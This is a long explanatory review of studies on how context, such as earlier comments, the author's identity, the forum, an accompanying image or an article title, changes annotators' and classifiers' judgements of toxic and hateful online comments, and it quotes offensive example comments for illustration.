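Anuchitanukul and colleagues also asked why the labels of the 1,070 tweets had changed. One of the three researchers, a fluent English speaker, read each tweet with its thread and assigned it to one of four categories.

| Verdict | Share of the 1,070 tweets |
|---|---|
| A reader needed the context to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The label without context was wrong, whatever the context | 21% |
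| The label with context was wrong, perhaps because the conversation misled the workers | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so both labels were arbitrary | 14% |

By this count, context was needed for about 590 of the 8,018 tweets, or 7% rather than 13%. The other changes were mistakes or guesses, some of which would probably have occurred even if the workers had judged the tweets twice without context.

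The verdicts are one researcher's judgements, and no second reader checked them. For example, one tweet calls a man "a disgusting excuse for a human". Workers labelled it abusive when they saw it alone, but not when they saw it in a thread about a president whom the other writers accused of sexual assault. The researcher decided that the tweet was abusive in either case and that the thread had misled the workers. Another reader might decide that the thread had helped the workers understand the tweet as harsh criticism of a politician over a grave accusation.

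The researcher also had to know both labels, because the categories refer to them. The researcher read only tweets whose label had changed, and workers may have misjudged some of the other 6,948 both times, including some whose meaning depended on a part of the thread they overlooked. The 55% therefore describes only the changes that occurred, not the share of tweets that need context.

The researchers took a random 250 of the tweets outside the arbitrary group and recorded what in the context had changed the label. Tweets that lost the abusive label mostly followed a neutral conversation (69%). In one, the writer cheers on mongooses and curses snakes. It reads like an attack on someone without the earlier tweet, which reports that a missing man was found inside a python. Tweets that gained the label most often followed a negative conversation (42%). Sarcasm, often the example given in papers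 on context, explained only 4% of the 250 changes, and the researchers could find no reason for 13%.

### The same ten annotators with and without context

Ljubešić and colleagues removed one source of doubt by having the same people work in both conditions. They took 10,759 English comments from 100 discussion threads under YouTube videos about COVID-19. The annotators were ten master's students at the University of Ljubljana, all native speakers of Slovenian who had each labelled about 20,000 English comments for earlier projects. They chose between four labels: acceptable, inappropriate (obscene or vulgar), offensive, and violent (inciting physical violence against a person or group).

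In the first round, the annotators labelled whole threads in order and knew which video each thread belonged to. Two weeks later, they labelled single comments in random order. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody judged the same comment twice, so no one could remember a thread while judging one of its comments alone. The researchers put the round with context first so that any gain in consistency from practice would favour the round without context, against the result they expected.

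They calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each annotator and the other nine. The median was 0.617 with context and 0.582 without it, and eight of the ten annotators agreed more with their colleagues when they had context. The difference was larger for replies than for comments that opened a new thread below the video:

| | Median alpha with context | Median alpha without context |
|---|---|---|
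| All comments | 0.617 | 0.582 |
| Opening comments | 0.617 | 0.607 |
| Replies | 0.600 | 0.548 |

This would be expected if replies depend more on what came before. Annotators also judged replies less consistently in both rounds. Replies were longer on average, at 177 characters against 147, so the researchers were wrong in first suspecting that replies were shorter and gave annotators less information. They suggest that a reply is tied to several earlier comments at once, which makes it hard to judge even for someone who has read them.

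Context made the annotators somewhat harsher. They chose a label other than "acceptable" 28.4% of the time with context and 25.9% without it, a small difference that a change of annotators cannot explain. Nearly all of the increase was in the "offensive" category. As on Wikipedia and Reddit, people found more to object to on YouTube once they had read the conversation.

The relative difference was greatest for the violent label, which made up only about 0.5% of labels. For each comment, the researchers paired every label given in context with every label given without it. In 62 pairs, the annotator with context chose violent and the one without it chose acceptable. The reverse occurred in 23 pairs, and in 52 both chose violent. But each comment had two labels in context and two without, which makes four pairs, so the 62 pairs could come from as few as 16 comments.

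One of these comments, "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb", appeared under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. The two annotators who knew this labelled the comment violent, and the two who didn't know it labelled the comment acceptable. In another case, an annotator without context took advice to drink disinfectant as incitement to self-harm, while those who saw the thread recognised it as a sarcastic remark about the president.

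Ljubešić and colleagues note that most of the extreme differences arose from the video's topic and the mood of the whole discussion, not from the comments directly above. An experiment that shows only the parent comment would miss many of these cases. The low rates of change on Wikipedia and news sites may therefore understate how often people would judge differently if they knew everything the commenters knew.

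### Whether agreement measures accuracy

Ljubešić and colleagues treat a higher alpha as a sign of better labels, and conclude that nobody should annotate hate speech outside its conversation. They acknowledge that agreement is far from a full measure of quality. The comment about the bomb shows why. The two annotators agreed perfectly in each round, once on "violent" and once on "acceptable", and alpha cannot be used to tell which pair was right. Similarly, everyone who reads "Found the short guy!" without its context may agree that it is harmless, and all miss the insult.

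The size of the gain is also open to question. Alpha allows for the disagreement that chance would produce, which grows when the rarer labels become more common. Treating the labels as a choice between acceptable and unacceptable gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If annotators had disagreed on 16% of comments in both rounds, alpha would have been

1 − 0.16 / (2 × 0.259 × 0.741) = 0.58

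without context and

1 − 0.16 / (2 × 0.284 × 0.716) = 0.61

with it. About two thirds of the reported gain could arise in this way, without the annotators disagreeing any less often. The statistical test behind the result (p = 0.014) is also weaker than it looks. It treats the ten annotators' values as independent, but when two annotators agree, both of their values rise.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether context increases agreement among annotators. On Wikipedia, the two alphas of 0.72 and 0.70 show no gain from context, but they come from only 123 texts. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowd-workers did a different task, rating automated assistants' replies for relevance and usefulness. They generally agreed more when they saw more of the dialogue, though for usefulness a shorter, more focused context also helped. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced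 Emotion Annotations* (2019), annotators rated the emotion in recorded statements, and agreed slightly but significantly more when the statements came in random order than in their original sequence.

Lower agreement need not mean worse labels either. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages judge what Reddit comments imply, with the thread in view. Many of the apparent disagreements that the researchers examined were defensible readings of an ambiguous comment, not careless errors. Even when context settles what a comment refers to, sensible people can disagree about whether it is hateful. Context can also create disagreement when it shows that a remark everyone considered harmless may be an insult.

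To measure the accuracy of labels directly, researchers would need to know what the writer meant or how the people in the conversation took it, and none of the experiments on toxicity and hate speech described here collected either. Pavlopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they assume labels given with context are more reliable. The assumption is reasonable because annotators who see the context have more of the relevant information, but it holds only if they read the context and use it well.

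### Annotators who skip the conversation, and annotators it sways

Crowd-workers have little reason to read more than they must. Yu and colleagues paid five cents per comment. A judgement took about ten seconds in their pilot study, and in the main study they blocked workers who averaged under five seconds over more than ten judgements. Xenos and colleagues write that the more context an experiment includes, and the subtler that context is, the harder it is to ensure that annotators have considered it.

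When annotators skip the context, the experiment underestimates the effect of context. Suppose that 80% of people find a comment toxic alone and only 20% do after reading its parent, so the true δ is 0.6. If half of the annotators who receive the parent ignore it and judge the comment alone, the toxic share with context is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The vote is then tied instead of clearly against the toxic label, and the measured δ is 0.3.

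To try to prevent this, Yu and colleagues imposed delays, and Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked an extra question about the parent comment. Only the workers with context answered that question, so only they had to think about toxicity twice for every comment, which may have made them more inclined to judge comments toxic.

Another approach is to show less context. Schouten and colleagues consider it impractical to ask annotators to read dozens of comments, so they divided long Reddit discussions into chains of about five, each comment replying to the one before. Ljubešić and colleagues found that labelling in context cost about as much as labelling without it. Their annotators labelled complete threads, so each comment they judged became context for the next. A project that samples single comments from millions of conversations would have to pay people to read earlier comments that they never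 label.

Annotators who read the conversation may give it too much weight. Yu and colleagues provided only the parent comment as context, partly because a full conversation can affect annotators' stance and bias their labels. The paper on emotion labels cites earlier work in which too little context made annotations noisy, while too much obscured other signals and lowered agreement among annotators. It also cites findings that context biases different people in different ways.

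In toxicity experiments, a hostile thread might make an innocent reply seem hostile, or a rude reply seem mild by comparison. The most direct evidence of this is the 10% of changed tweets in which the conversation may have misled workers, and that figure is based on one reader's opinion. Yue found that on news sites, annotators who saw the context were especially likely to call a reply toxic if its parent was toxic. This could equally be a sign of bias or of good reading, since people do answer insults with insults.

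Researchers could separate the effect of a parent comment's tone from the effect of what it clarifies about the reply by showing some annotators a parent comment from an unrelated conversation. A hostile but irrelevant parent would not help annotators understand the reply, so if it still raised the share of replies judged toxic, its tone would be the cause. None of the experiments on Wikipedia, Twitter, news sites, Reddit or YouTube included such a group.

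## Experiments that vary the speaker, the community or the accompanying image

Besides what came before a comment, readers often know who wrote it or what kind of forum it appears in, and they can see any picture that goes with it. Researchers have studied all three kinds of context, though often with weaker designs than the experiments on parent comments.

### Telling annotators who wrote a tweet

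Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether people judge tweets in African American English differently when they have information about the author. Many African Americans, but not all, use this dialect, as do some other people. The researchers took 1,351 tweets from two widely used datasets of offensive language and used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. Three separate groups of crowd-workers rated the tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group of 110 saw only the text, a second group of 143 also saw the estimated dialect, and a third group of 81 saw the text and the author's likely race. Workers answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

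| Tweets in African American English | Text only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offends the worker: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offends the worker: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

Answers were scored 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. When workers saw either the tweet's dialect or its author's likely race, the average answer to whether the tweet could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44. The average answer to whether it offended the workers themselves fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when they saw the author's likely race. It fell less when they saw the dialect, and that change was not statistically significant.

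In the instructions, the researchers also told these workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and gave a reclaimed slur as an example. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of information about the author and a rule for applying it. No group saw the same tweets attributed to white authors, so the experiment cannot show whether the words would have seemed worse coming from an outsider.

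Sap and colleagues point out that about 75% of their workers were white, and that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have affected their answers. The groups were also small for the number of tweets. The 81 workers who saw the tweet author's likely race rated an average of about 83 tweets each, so a few unusually lenient people could have lowered the result.

Labels made without information about the author also affect classifiers trained on them. The researchers trained a classifier on one of the two datasets and tested it on tweets that the dataset's annotators had not labelled offensive. It flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), another team found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

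*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) assumes that the original labels of such tweets are wrong, because annotators who know the dialect and race do not mark them as abusive. This overstates the result, since workers who saw the likely race still answered that the tweet could offend someone 30% of the time, and answered "maybe" another 28% of the time.

### One sentence in two invented settings

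Researchers who study real tweets usually have to guess who wrote them. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, avoided this by inventing the speakers. They took 1,000 statements from a website that collects microaggressions, which are everyday remarks that slight members of a group, often unintentionally. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to write two settings for each statement, one that would make it harmless and one that would make it offensive, each with a situation, a speaker and a listener. "Thats a good girl" is praise when a parent says it to a daughter, but demeaning when a male boss says it to a female employee. "CAN YOU HEAR ME?" is harmless in a phone call, but annotators found it offensive when a male manager said it to a female subordinate in a meeting.

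GPT-3.5 generated two settings for each of 982 statements, and annotators rated how offensive each statement was in each setting. The tests used only the 344 combinations of statement and setting on which all three annotators agreed. These combinations correspond to 172 statements, or 18% of the 982, and half of them were offensive and half harmless.

That 18% does not measure how often context reverses a judgement. A single dissenting annotator was enough to exclude a combination, so the true share in this collection could be much higher. But the researchers chose statements likely to be ambiguous, and GPT-3.5 wrote the settings specifically to reverse the judgement. The annotators also saw both settings together and had to say which made the statement more offensive, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected a difference.

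The settings usually differ in several ways at once. "Wow! You're so articulate!!" was offensive from a white person to a Black person in a professional setting, but harmless from a professor to a student in class. Race, relationship and place all changed, so the ratings cannot show which mattered. Workplaces made up 28% of the settings that annotators chose as more offensive and 6% of those they chose as less offensive, while for families the shares were 3% and 11%. This fits other research in which people tolerate rude language more among those they know well, but it may also reflect where GPT-3.5 tends to set offensive remarks.

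These pairs are a strict test for classifiers, because one that receives only the statement gets exactly one answer right in each pair, for an accuracy of 50%. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters that scored exactly 50% without the setting and 67% with it, and a larger version scored 71%. GPT-3.5 had written the settings but scored only 55%, because it called almost every statement offensive.

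### What one forum removes and another keeps

Reddit consists of more than a million forums, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators enforce their own rules as well as those of the site. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) studied how much standards differ between subreddits. They recorded comments as users posted them and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 popular subreddits.

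The researchers then trained a separate classifier for each forum to predict what its moderators would remove, and ran the comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate what every forum would have done with a comment posted elsewhere. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) explains that a rule counted as nearly universal if it emerged from comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers marked for removal. These rules covered racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs and abuse of moderators. Mockery of religion or nationality and hostility toward immigrants broke the rules only in some groups of forums. Comments about Donald Trump were widely unwelcome, but whether moderators removed support for him or criticism of him depended on the forum.

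These comparisons between forums are predictions. Chandrasekharan and colleagues did not observe moderators removing a comment in one forum and keeping the same comment in another. Two classifiers may also disagree because they learned from different examples, even if the moderators of both forums would have agreed. Written rules are more direct evidence that standards differ. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that some forums explicitly allow vulgar or sexualized comments that the great majority prohibit.

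Removal records also don't reliably show whether anyone found a comment toxic, because they don't give the reason for the removal. Some forums appear to remove comments that only say thank you, and a forum for questions to scientists removes answers that rely on high-school science. Many forums also use a program that can check comments against a list of forbidden words, so a comment may disappear without anyone having read it. A comment that upset many readers may remain because the moderators missed it or decided to tolerate it. The records can show what a forum enforces, but researchers would have to ask members and outsiders to judge the same comment to learn whether they read it differently.

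In *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017) studied ordinary words that extremists use as code to evade filters, such as "skypes" for Jews. Annotators rated one set of posts containing these words from an extremist community on Twitter and a different set from a general sample of tweets. They agreed more about the extremist posts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 compared with 0.68 for the general sample, and their majority ratings caught all the hateful uses in the extremist posts.

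Participants recognized hate speech written in code words without an explanation of the code, probably because the rest of the sentence often made the meaning clear. "Skypes and googles must be expelled from our homelands" is recognizably hateful even to someone who has never seen the code words. The experiment shows that a list of words is a poor test for hate speech, but not that people in different communities read the same sentence differently.

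### One caption with two pictures

Researchers at Facebook built a dataset of memes, which are images with captions, in which the picture is essential to judging whether a meme is hateful. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, illustrate this with the caption "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a picture of roses but mean over a picture of a skunk. They invented this example to avoid printing real hate speech. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a meme from the dataset whose caption includes the word "blast". The word suggests an explosion and invokes a racist stereotype over a picture of a man in traditional dress, but it suggests having fun over a picture of friends dancing at a party.

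To build the dataset, the researchers started with more than a million images from public social media groups. They discarded images that were not memes, and memes with slurs, which are hateful whatever the picture. Trained annotators recreated the remaining memes with licensed photographs, and others judged whether the results were hateful. For each hateful meme, annotators then looked for a small change to the picture or the caption that would make it harmless. The final dataset contains 10,000 memes, which took annotators an average of 27 minutes each.

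In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only because of the combination of picture and caption, and 10% are hateful because of the picture or the caption alone. Another 40% are altered, harmless versions of hateful memes, and the remaining 10% are other harmless memes. In 2020, a classifier that read only the caption was right 63% of the time, and classifiers that saw only the picture were right about 53% of the time, slightly better than guessing. The best classifier that used both was right 69% of the time, while human annotators were right 85% of the time.

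The dataset shows that a picture can reverse the meaning of a caption, but it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens online, because the annotators created the reversals deliberately. The researchers also did not ask people to rate the captions without the pictures. A meme differs from a comment in a conversation because its author usually chose both the picture and the caption, so anyone who sees only the caption is missing part of the message. A parent comment is a separate message, usually written by someone else. Madhyastha and colleagues also treat memes as a different type of content from comments that respond to a picture.

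General-purpose AI models can now judge memes without special training, though their results vary widely. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested several on the 354 test memes in another dataset, HarMeme. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an accuracy of 79% and a ROC AUC of 0.78, while Kimi K2.6 ranked the memes only slightly better than chance. The 79% can't be compared with the 85% that people achieved on Hateful Memes, because the two datasets contain different memes. Special training still helps, and *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) reports the best results so far on three public collections of hateful memes, from a model that learns background knowledge before it learns to detect hate.

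### Comments under a picture, judged by different groups

The text around a meme may matter too. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) gives models 2,455 memes with and without the posts they came from. For human annotators, the main evidence on this kind of context comes from Madhyastha and colleagues, who used 1,500 removed Reddit comments. They showed some people only the comment and others the comment beneath the title and image of the original post. The majority judgment was toxic for 28% of comments shown alone and 31% of comments shown with the title and image.

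The researchers conclude that context increases perceived toxicity, but their own figures suggest that it did not make the comments themselves seem more toxic. Individual annotators gave a toxic label 33.5% of the time without context and 37.9% of the time with it. Those who saw the context and chose "toxic" also had to mark what was toxic. In 81.2% of these cases they marked the comment, either alone or together with the title or image, and in 15.7% they marked only the title or image. The share of all judgements with context in which the comment itself was toxic is therefore

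0.379 × 0.812 = 0.31,

or 31%, slightly less than the 33.5% without context. Toxic titles and images can account for the whole increase. The paper also gives "p > 0.05" for a difference between the two conditions that it calls significant, which may be a misprint.

The researchers divided the comments at random into three batches of 500 and used them to compare annotators by gender, politics and age. The table shows the share of comments that a majority of each group called toxic.

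| Annotators | Comment only | With title and image |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left-leaning | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centre | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right-leaning | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Under 30 | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| 30 or over | 29.6% | 34.2% |

Politics made the largest difference within a batch. Left-leaning annotators found nearly three times as many comments toxic as right-leaning annotators when both groups saw only the comment, and seven times as many samples when both also saw the title and image. Only the right-leaning group's figure fell with context. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, such people were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so the effect of knowing a speaker's dialect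 may depend on who is judging.

With context, the share of comments labelled toxic rose by 5 percentage points among women and 4 among men, although the researchers write that context affected only women's judgements. Women and men differed more in detecting sarcasm. Women detected it in 22% of comments shown alone and 37% of those shown with context, compared with 24% and 26% for men. The differences in toxicity labels between younger and older annotators were not statistically significant.

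Each group gave three votes per sample, or 1,500 votes per condition, and one worker could rate up to 50 samples. As few as 30 people could therefore have produced each figure in the table. Different people rated the samples with and without context, so the fall among right-leaning annotators might reflect who happened to take part.

Without context, men and women called about half of the comments in their batch toxic, while younger and older annotators called only about a quarter of theirs toxic. This gap of about 23 percentage points is far larger than the effect of context in any group. Chance differences between random batches of 500 comments could not produce it, and neither could age or gender, since each comparison covered adults of both genders and all ages. Most likely, different workers applied different standards.

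Agreement between annotators was lower with context in every batch. Kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20 in the comparison by gender, from 0.22 to 0.10 by age and from 0.11 to 0.09 by politics. Ljubešić and colleagues found that agreement on YouTube comments was higher with context, but their annotators judged only the comment in both rounds. The Reddit annotators with context also judged the title and image, so they had more to disagree about.

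### Toxicity as a property of an event

Most of these researchers treat context as evidence for the right label for a text. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that a text has no such label. They define toxicity as a property of an event in which an audience interprets a message in a particular context, perceives it as violating a norm and experiences stress as a result. By this definition, an obscene message in Chinese is not toxic when sent to someone who cannot read it, even if the sender was hostile. A joke that the speaker considers a compliment can be toxic if it distresses the listener.

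They represent an event as a message *x*, a context *C* and an audience member *a*. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe how *a* receives the message: ν is the degree to which *a* perceives a norm violation, and σ is the stress that this causes. The event's toxicity for that person is

τ = g(ν, σ),

where *g* never decreases when ν or σ rises, and is zero if either of them is zero. Berezin and colleagues leave the exact function open and suggest the product νσ or the smaller of the two numbers. The toxicity for a group is a weighted average of the values for its members.

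Suppose a boss says "Thats a good girl" to an employee in front of nine colleagues. If ν is 0.9 and σ is 0.8 for the employee, and 0.4 and 0.1 for each colleague, the products are 0.72 and 0.04. With equal weights, the group's toxicity is (0.72 + 9 × 0.04) / 10, or about 0.11. If the employee receives half of the total weight because the remark was aimed at her, the group's toxicity is 0.38. Whoever sets the weights therefore strongly influences the result.

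By this definition, the annotation experiments measured only part of toxicity, because their annotators judged whether a comment was offensive or abusive, which is closest to ν, not how much stress it caused. Sap and colleagues came closest to measuring stress when they asked workers about their own offence, but the tweets were not written for those workers.

Berezin and colleagues propose five tests for detection systems. The first keeps the words the same and changes the context, as Zhou and colleagues did. The second changes the words but keeps the harm, for example by replacing an open insult with a coded one. In the third, researchers withhold information about the speaker or the audience, and the system should become less certain or pass the case to a person. The fourth gives the system evidence of stress, which it should distinguish from mere controversy or an organized campaign of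 complaints. The fifth changes the platform's rules, and the system's measurement should stay the same even if the resulting action changes. Berezin and colleagues do not apply these tests to any system in the paper.

One objection is that moderation at scale needs a label for each text. Kiela and colleagues note that people cannot inspect everything on the internet, so software has to do much of the moderation, and a platform often has to act before it knows who will read a post or how they will react. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that much of the relevant information may be missing and that they do not offer a complete working system. They suggest estimating toxicity for an expected audience, and they would keep existing text classifiers as estimates of ν, provided their makers state the assumed context.

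A platform needs a decision for each post, even when two posts contain the same sentence. Software can treat those posts differently if it receives each post's thread and the name of the forum, so the need for scale does not justify ignoring context that the platform already has.

The objection is stronger against the requirement to measure stress. Reactions occur only after people have read a post, so a filter that acts before publication can only predict them. Measuring stress may also require sensitive personal data, as Berezin and colleagues acknowledge. The rule that toxicity is zero without stress also implies, awkwardly, that a slur would not be toxic to someone who has heard it so often that it no longer causes stress. A same-sex couple's wedding announcement, meanwhile, could count as toxic for readers who consider it immoral and find it upsetting. A platform could avoid this by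 deciding that those readers' norms do not count, but the framework does not specify which norms should.

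## Gao and Huang's 2017 test of classifiers that read the article title and user name

Researchers began giving classifiers context before most of these experiments on annotators. In *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, Gao and Huang (2017) built two hate speech classifiers that received each comment along with the news article's title and the commenter's user name. Both scored slightly higher with the title and user name, but they may only have learned which articles attract hateful comments and which users write them.

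### Ten discussions on Fox News

The data are 1,528 comments that 678 users posted under ten widely read Fox News articles in August 2016. Gao and Huang chose the ten discussions by hand but had every comment in them labelled, so the dataset includes hateful comments that a search for slurs would have missed. Annotators judged 435 of the comments (28%) hateful, a share that reflects the choice of discussions. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Both Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Approaches* (Gao, 2018), a master's thesis that describes the same experiment in more detail, reports a share of only 0.6% among 5,000 random tweets.

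Some of the comments are hateful only when read with the article's title. "Merkel would never say NO" is obscure on its own, but it is a vicious insult to a female politician under an article about a German rape law known as "no means no", passed after assaults in Cologne. Another comment, "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa", misspells the Spanish for "no work, no beer". Under an article about work requirements for food stamps, it implies that Latino immigrants abuse welfare.

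The two annotators were high-school students, both native English speakers with a good knowledge of US politics. After several rounds of practice and discussion, they labelled the same 648 comments from four discussions and reached a kappa of 0.98. If 28% of those comments were hateful, as in the whole dataset, chance agreement would have been about 0.59, and the students would have disagreed on only about five comments. The rule that one annotator's vote was enough to label a comment hateful would therefore have affected very few labels. One of the students then labelled the other 880 comments alone.

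Such high agreement is rare in this field. It shows that two people had learned to apply the guidelines in the same way, but other readers might not agree with them. Some of the guidelines are debatable, since they count insulting belief systems and calling activists crazy as hate speech, but not insulting other anonymous users. Nobody labelled the comments without context, so the dataset cannot show how many labels depended on it.

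### How the two classifiers worked

One classifier used logistic regression, which describes a text by a long list of numbers called features, multiplies each by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. Gao and Huang used four kinds of features:

- sequences of two to four characters, which can reveal a misspelled slur
- single words and pairs of words
- totals for 125 categories of words in LIWC, a dictionary for psychological text analysis
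- totals for eight emotions, such as anger and fear, and for positive and negative words

They extracted these features from the comment, and then also from the title and the user name.

The other classifier was a neural network with three LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a text one item at a time and stores a memory of earlier items as a list of numbers, learning what to keep and what to discard. One LSTM processed the words of the comment, another the words of the title, and the third the characters of the user name. Each processed its text both forwards and backwards. LSTMs were common in 2017, but newer designs have since replaced them for most such tasks.

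The LSTM for the comment also had an attention mechanism, which helps with long comments that contain only one hateful sentence. If *h*ᵢ is the LSTM's memory at word *i*, attention gives that word a weight αᵢ and summarizes the comment as

s = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. A hateful phrase can then dominate the summary even if a hundred harmless words surround it. The network's last layer combined the outputs for the comment, title and user name into one probability.

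### Small gains from context

The researchers tested both classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the comments into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

| Input | Logistic regression: F1 | Logistic regression: ROC AUC | Network: F1 | Network: ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.517 | 0.750 | 0.499 | 0.735 |
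| Comment and user name | 0.518 | 0.765 | 0.489 | 0.748 |
| Comment and title | 0.523 | 0.761 | 0.548 | 0.760 |
| All three | 0.542 | 0.778 | 0.532 | 0.766 |

These scores are low. A program that flagged every comment would have a precision of 0.285 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.44.

With both the title and the user name, logistic regression found about 17 more of the 435 hateful comments and raised about ten more false alarms. The neural network found about 27 more when it received the title, with about five more false alarms. The user name alone lowered the network's F1, because the network flagged more harmless comments without finding more hateful ones. Adding the user name still raised ROC AUC, which means the network ranked hateful comments above harmless ones slightly more often.

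Differences of this size could partly be due to chance. A network can score differently each time it is trained because training starts from random weights. Gao and Huang report neither repeated runs nor a significance test. They also picked the best version of each classifier by its score on the test folds, which tends to inflate that version's score.

### The larger gain from combining classifiers

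The highest F1 was 0.600, from an ensemble that took the higher of the two classifiers' scores for each comment. The baseline was 0.504, from logistic regression on the comment's character sequences alone. Context accounts for only part of this 0.096 gain. Adding the other features of the comment raised F1 by 0.013, and adding the title and user name raised it by another 0.025. The remaining 0.058 came from combining logistic regression with the network.

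The network in the ensemble also received the title, so context may have contributed to that last step. To check this, the researchers would have needed to combine two classifiers that received only the comment, but they report no such test.

Gao's analysis suggests that the two classifiers complemented each other mainly through strengths that don't require a title or user name. Of the 294 hateful comments the ensemble found, both classifiers found 146, only logistic regression found 77 and only the network found 71. Logistic regression was better at catching misspellings such as "femanazis" and abuse in capital letters. The network was better with long arguments and with sentences such as "blacks Love being victims", in which no single word is hateful.

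The ensemble also flagged more comments, about 545 compared with about 390 for logistic regression with context. It found about 70 more hateful comments but raised about 80 more false alarms. ROC AUC rose only from 0.778 to 0.794, so logistic regression alone might have achieved some of the gain in F1 with a lower threshold for flagging.

According to the paper's abstract, combining the classifiers improved F1 by "another 7%", but the gain in the reported scores is between five and six percentage points over either classifier alone. In 2025, *Context Matters* repeated the 7% figure and also listed other comments in the thread among the classifiers' inputs, although neither classifier received them.

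### What a title can add

The design of the classifiers limits what they could learn from a title. Logistic regression adds up the contributions of its features. The network, as Gao and Huang describe it, does the same in its last layer, which joins three outputs that do not influence one another. In both cases, the probability *p* that a comment is hateful has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + C(comment) + T(title) + U(user name),

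where *b* is a constant and *C*, *T* and *U* are the contributions of the three texts.

All comments under an article have the same title, so *T* is the same for all of them. Suppose a title doubles the odds of hate. A comment whose own words give it a 20% probability of being hateful (odds of 1 to 4) then rises to 33% (odds of 2 to 4). So does every other comment in the discussion that started at 20%, even if the title has no bearing on what it means. The classifiers therefore could not learn that "Merkel would never say NO" becomes an insult under an article about rape while a neighbouring comment stays harmless.

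The classifiers could, however, learn that some discussions are more hateful than others, which can raise their scores considerably. Suppose that 45% of comments were hateful in five of the discussions and 12% in the other five, which gives roughly the dataset's overall share. A program that ranked comments only by their article would have a ROC AUC of 0.70, higher than the 0.678 scored by the simplest network in the study, an LSTM that processed the comment in one direction without attention.

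Including the title may also help a classifier interpret the words in the comment. If one discussion about Muslims contains many hateful comments, a classifier trained without titles may learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of hate. With the title, it can associate some of the hate with that discussion instead. Gao and Huang found that even the ensemble made this kind of mistake and tended to flag comments that repeatedly mentioned Muslims or Black Lives Matter.

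Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed a similar problem on Twitter. They trained a classifier on a dataset with many sexist tweets about women in sport, then ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most about 5% were.

The paper does not explain how the researchers formed the folds, so it is unclear whether the gain from titles would carry over to new articles. If they assigned comments at random, about 138 of the roughly 153 comments in a test comment's discussion were in the training data. The classifier could then learn from the labels how hateful each discussion was and recognize the discussion by its title. If they split the file in its original order, each fold may have nearly matched one discussion, which would have made the test much harder. A clear test would train on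 nine discussions and test on the tenth, but it would still cover only ten articles from one month.

In one example from Gao's thesis, only the network detected the comment "There is no law that will civilize the uncivilized", which refers to refugees and appeared under an article about the Cologne assaults. The title may have helped, but Gao does not report whether the network also detected the comment without it.

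### What a user name can add

User names raise the same problem, because many people commented more than once. At most 677 of the 678 users can have written only one comment, so at least 851 comments (56%) came from people who wrote several. With random folds, about nine in ten of those comments would have another by the same person in the training data, so at least half of all test comments would come from users who also appear in the training data.

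*On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) describes a simple remedy, keeping all of a user's tweets in the same fold. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete retested two leading classifiers that had reported F1 scores above 0.90 on a popular Twitter dataset. The scores fell below 0.80 when the researchers corrected other errors, and below 0.44 when the test included only users absent from the training data. Two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in that dataset, so separating users could have a much smaller effect on the Fox News comments.

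A user name can also reveal something about a person the classifier has never encountered. Gao and Huang's example is "nocommie11", which contains a slur for communists. But the annotation guidelines listed "bad screen names" among the signs of hate, so a name could influence the annotators' label as well as the classifier's prediction. The user-name result may partly show that the classifier had learned this guideline. A classifier that relies on names will also tend to flag harmless comments by people with offensive names and miss hateful comments by people with bland ones.

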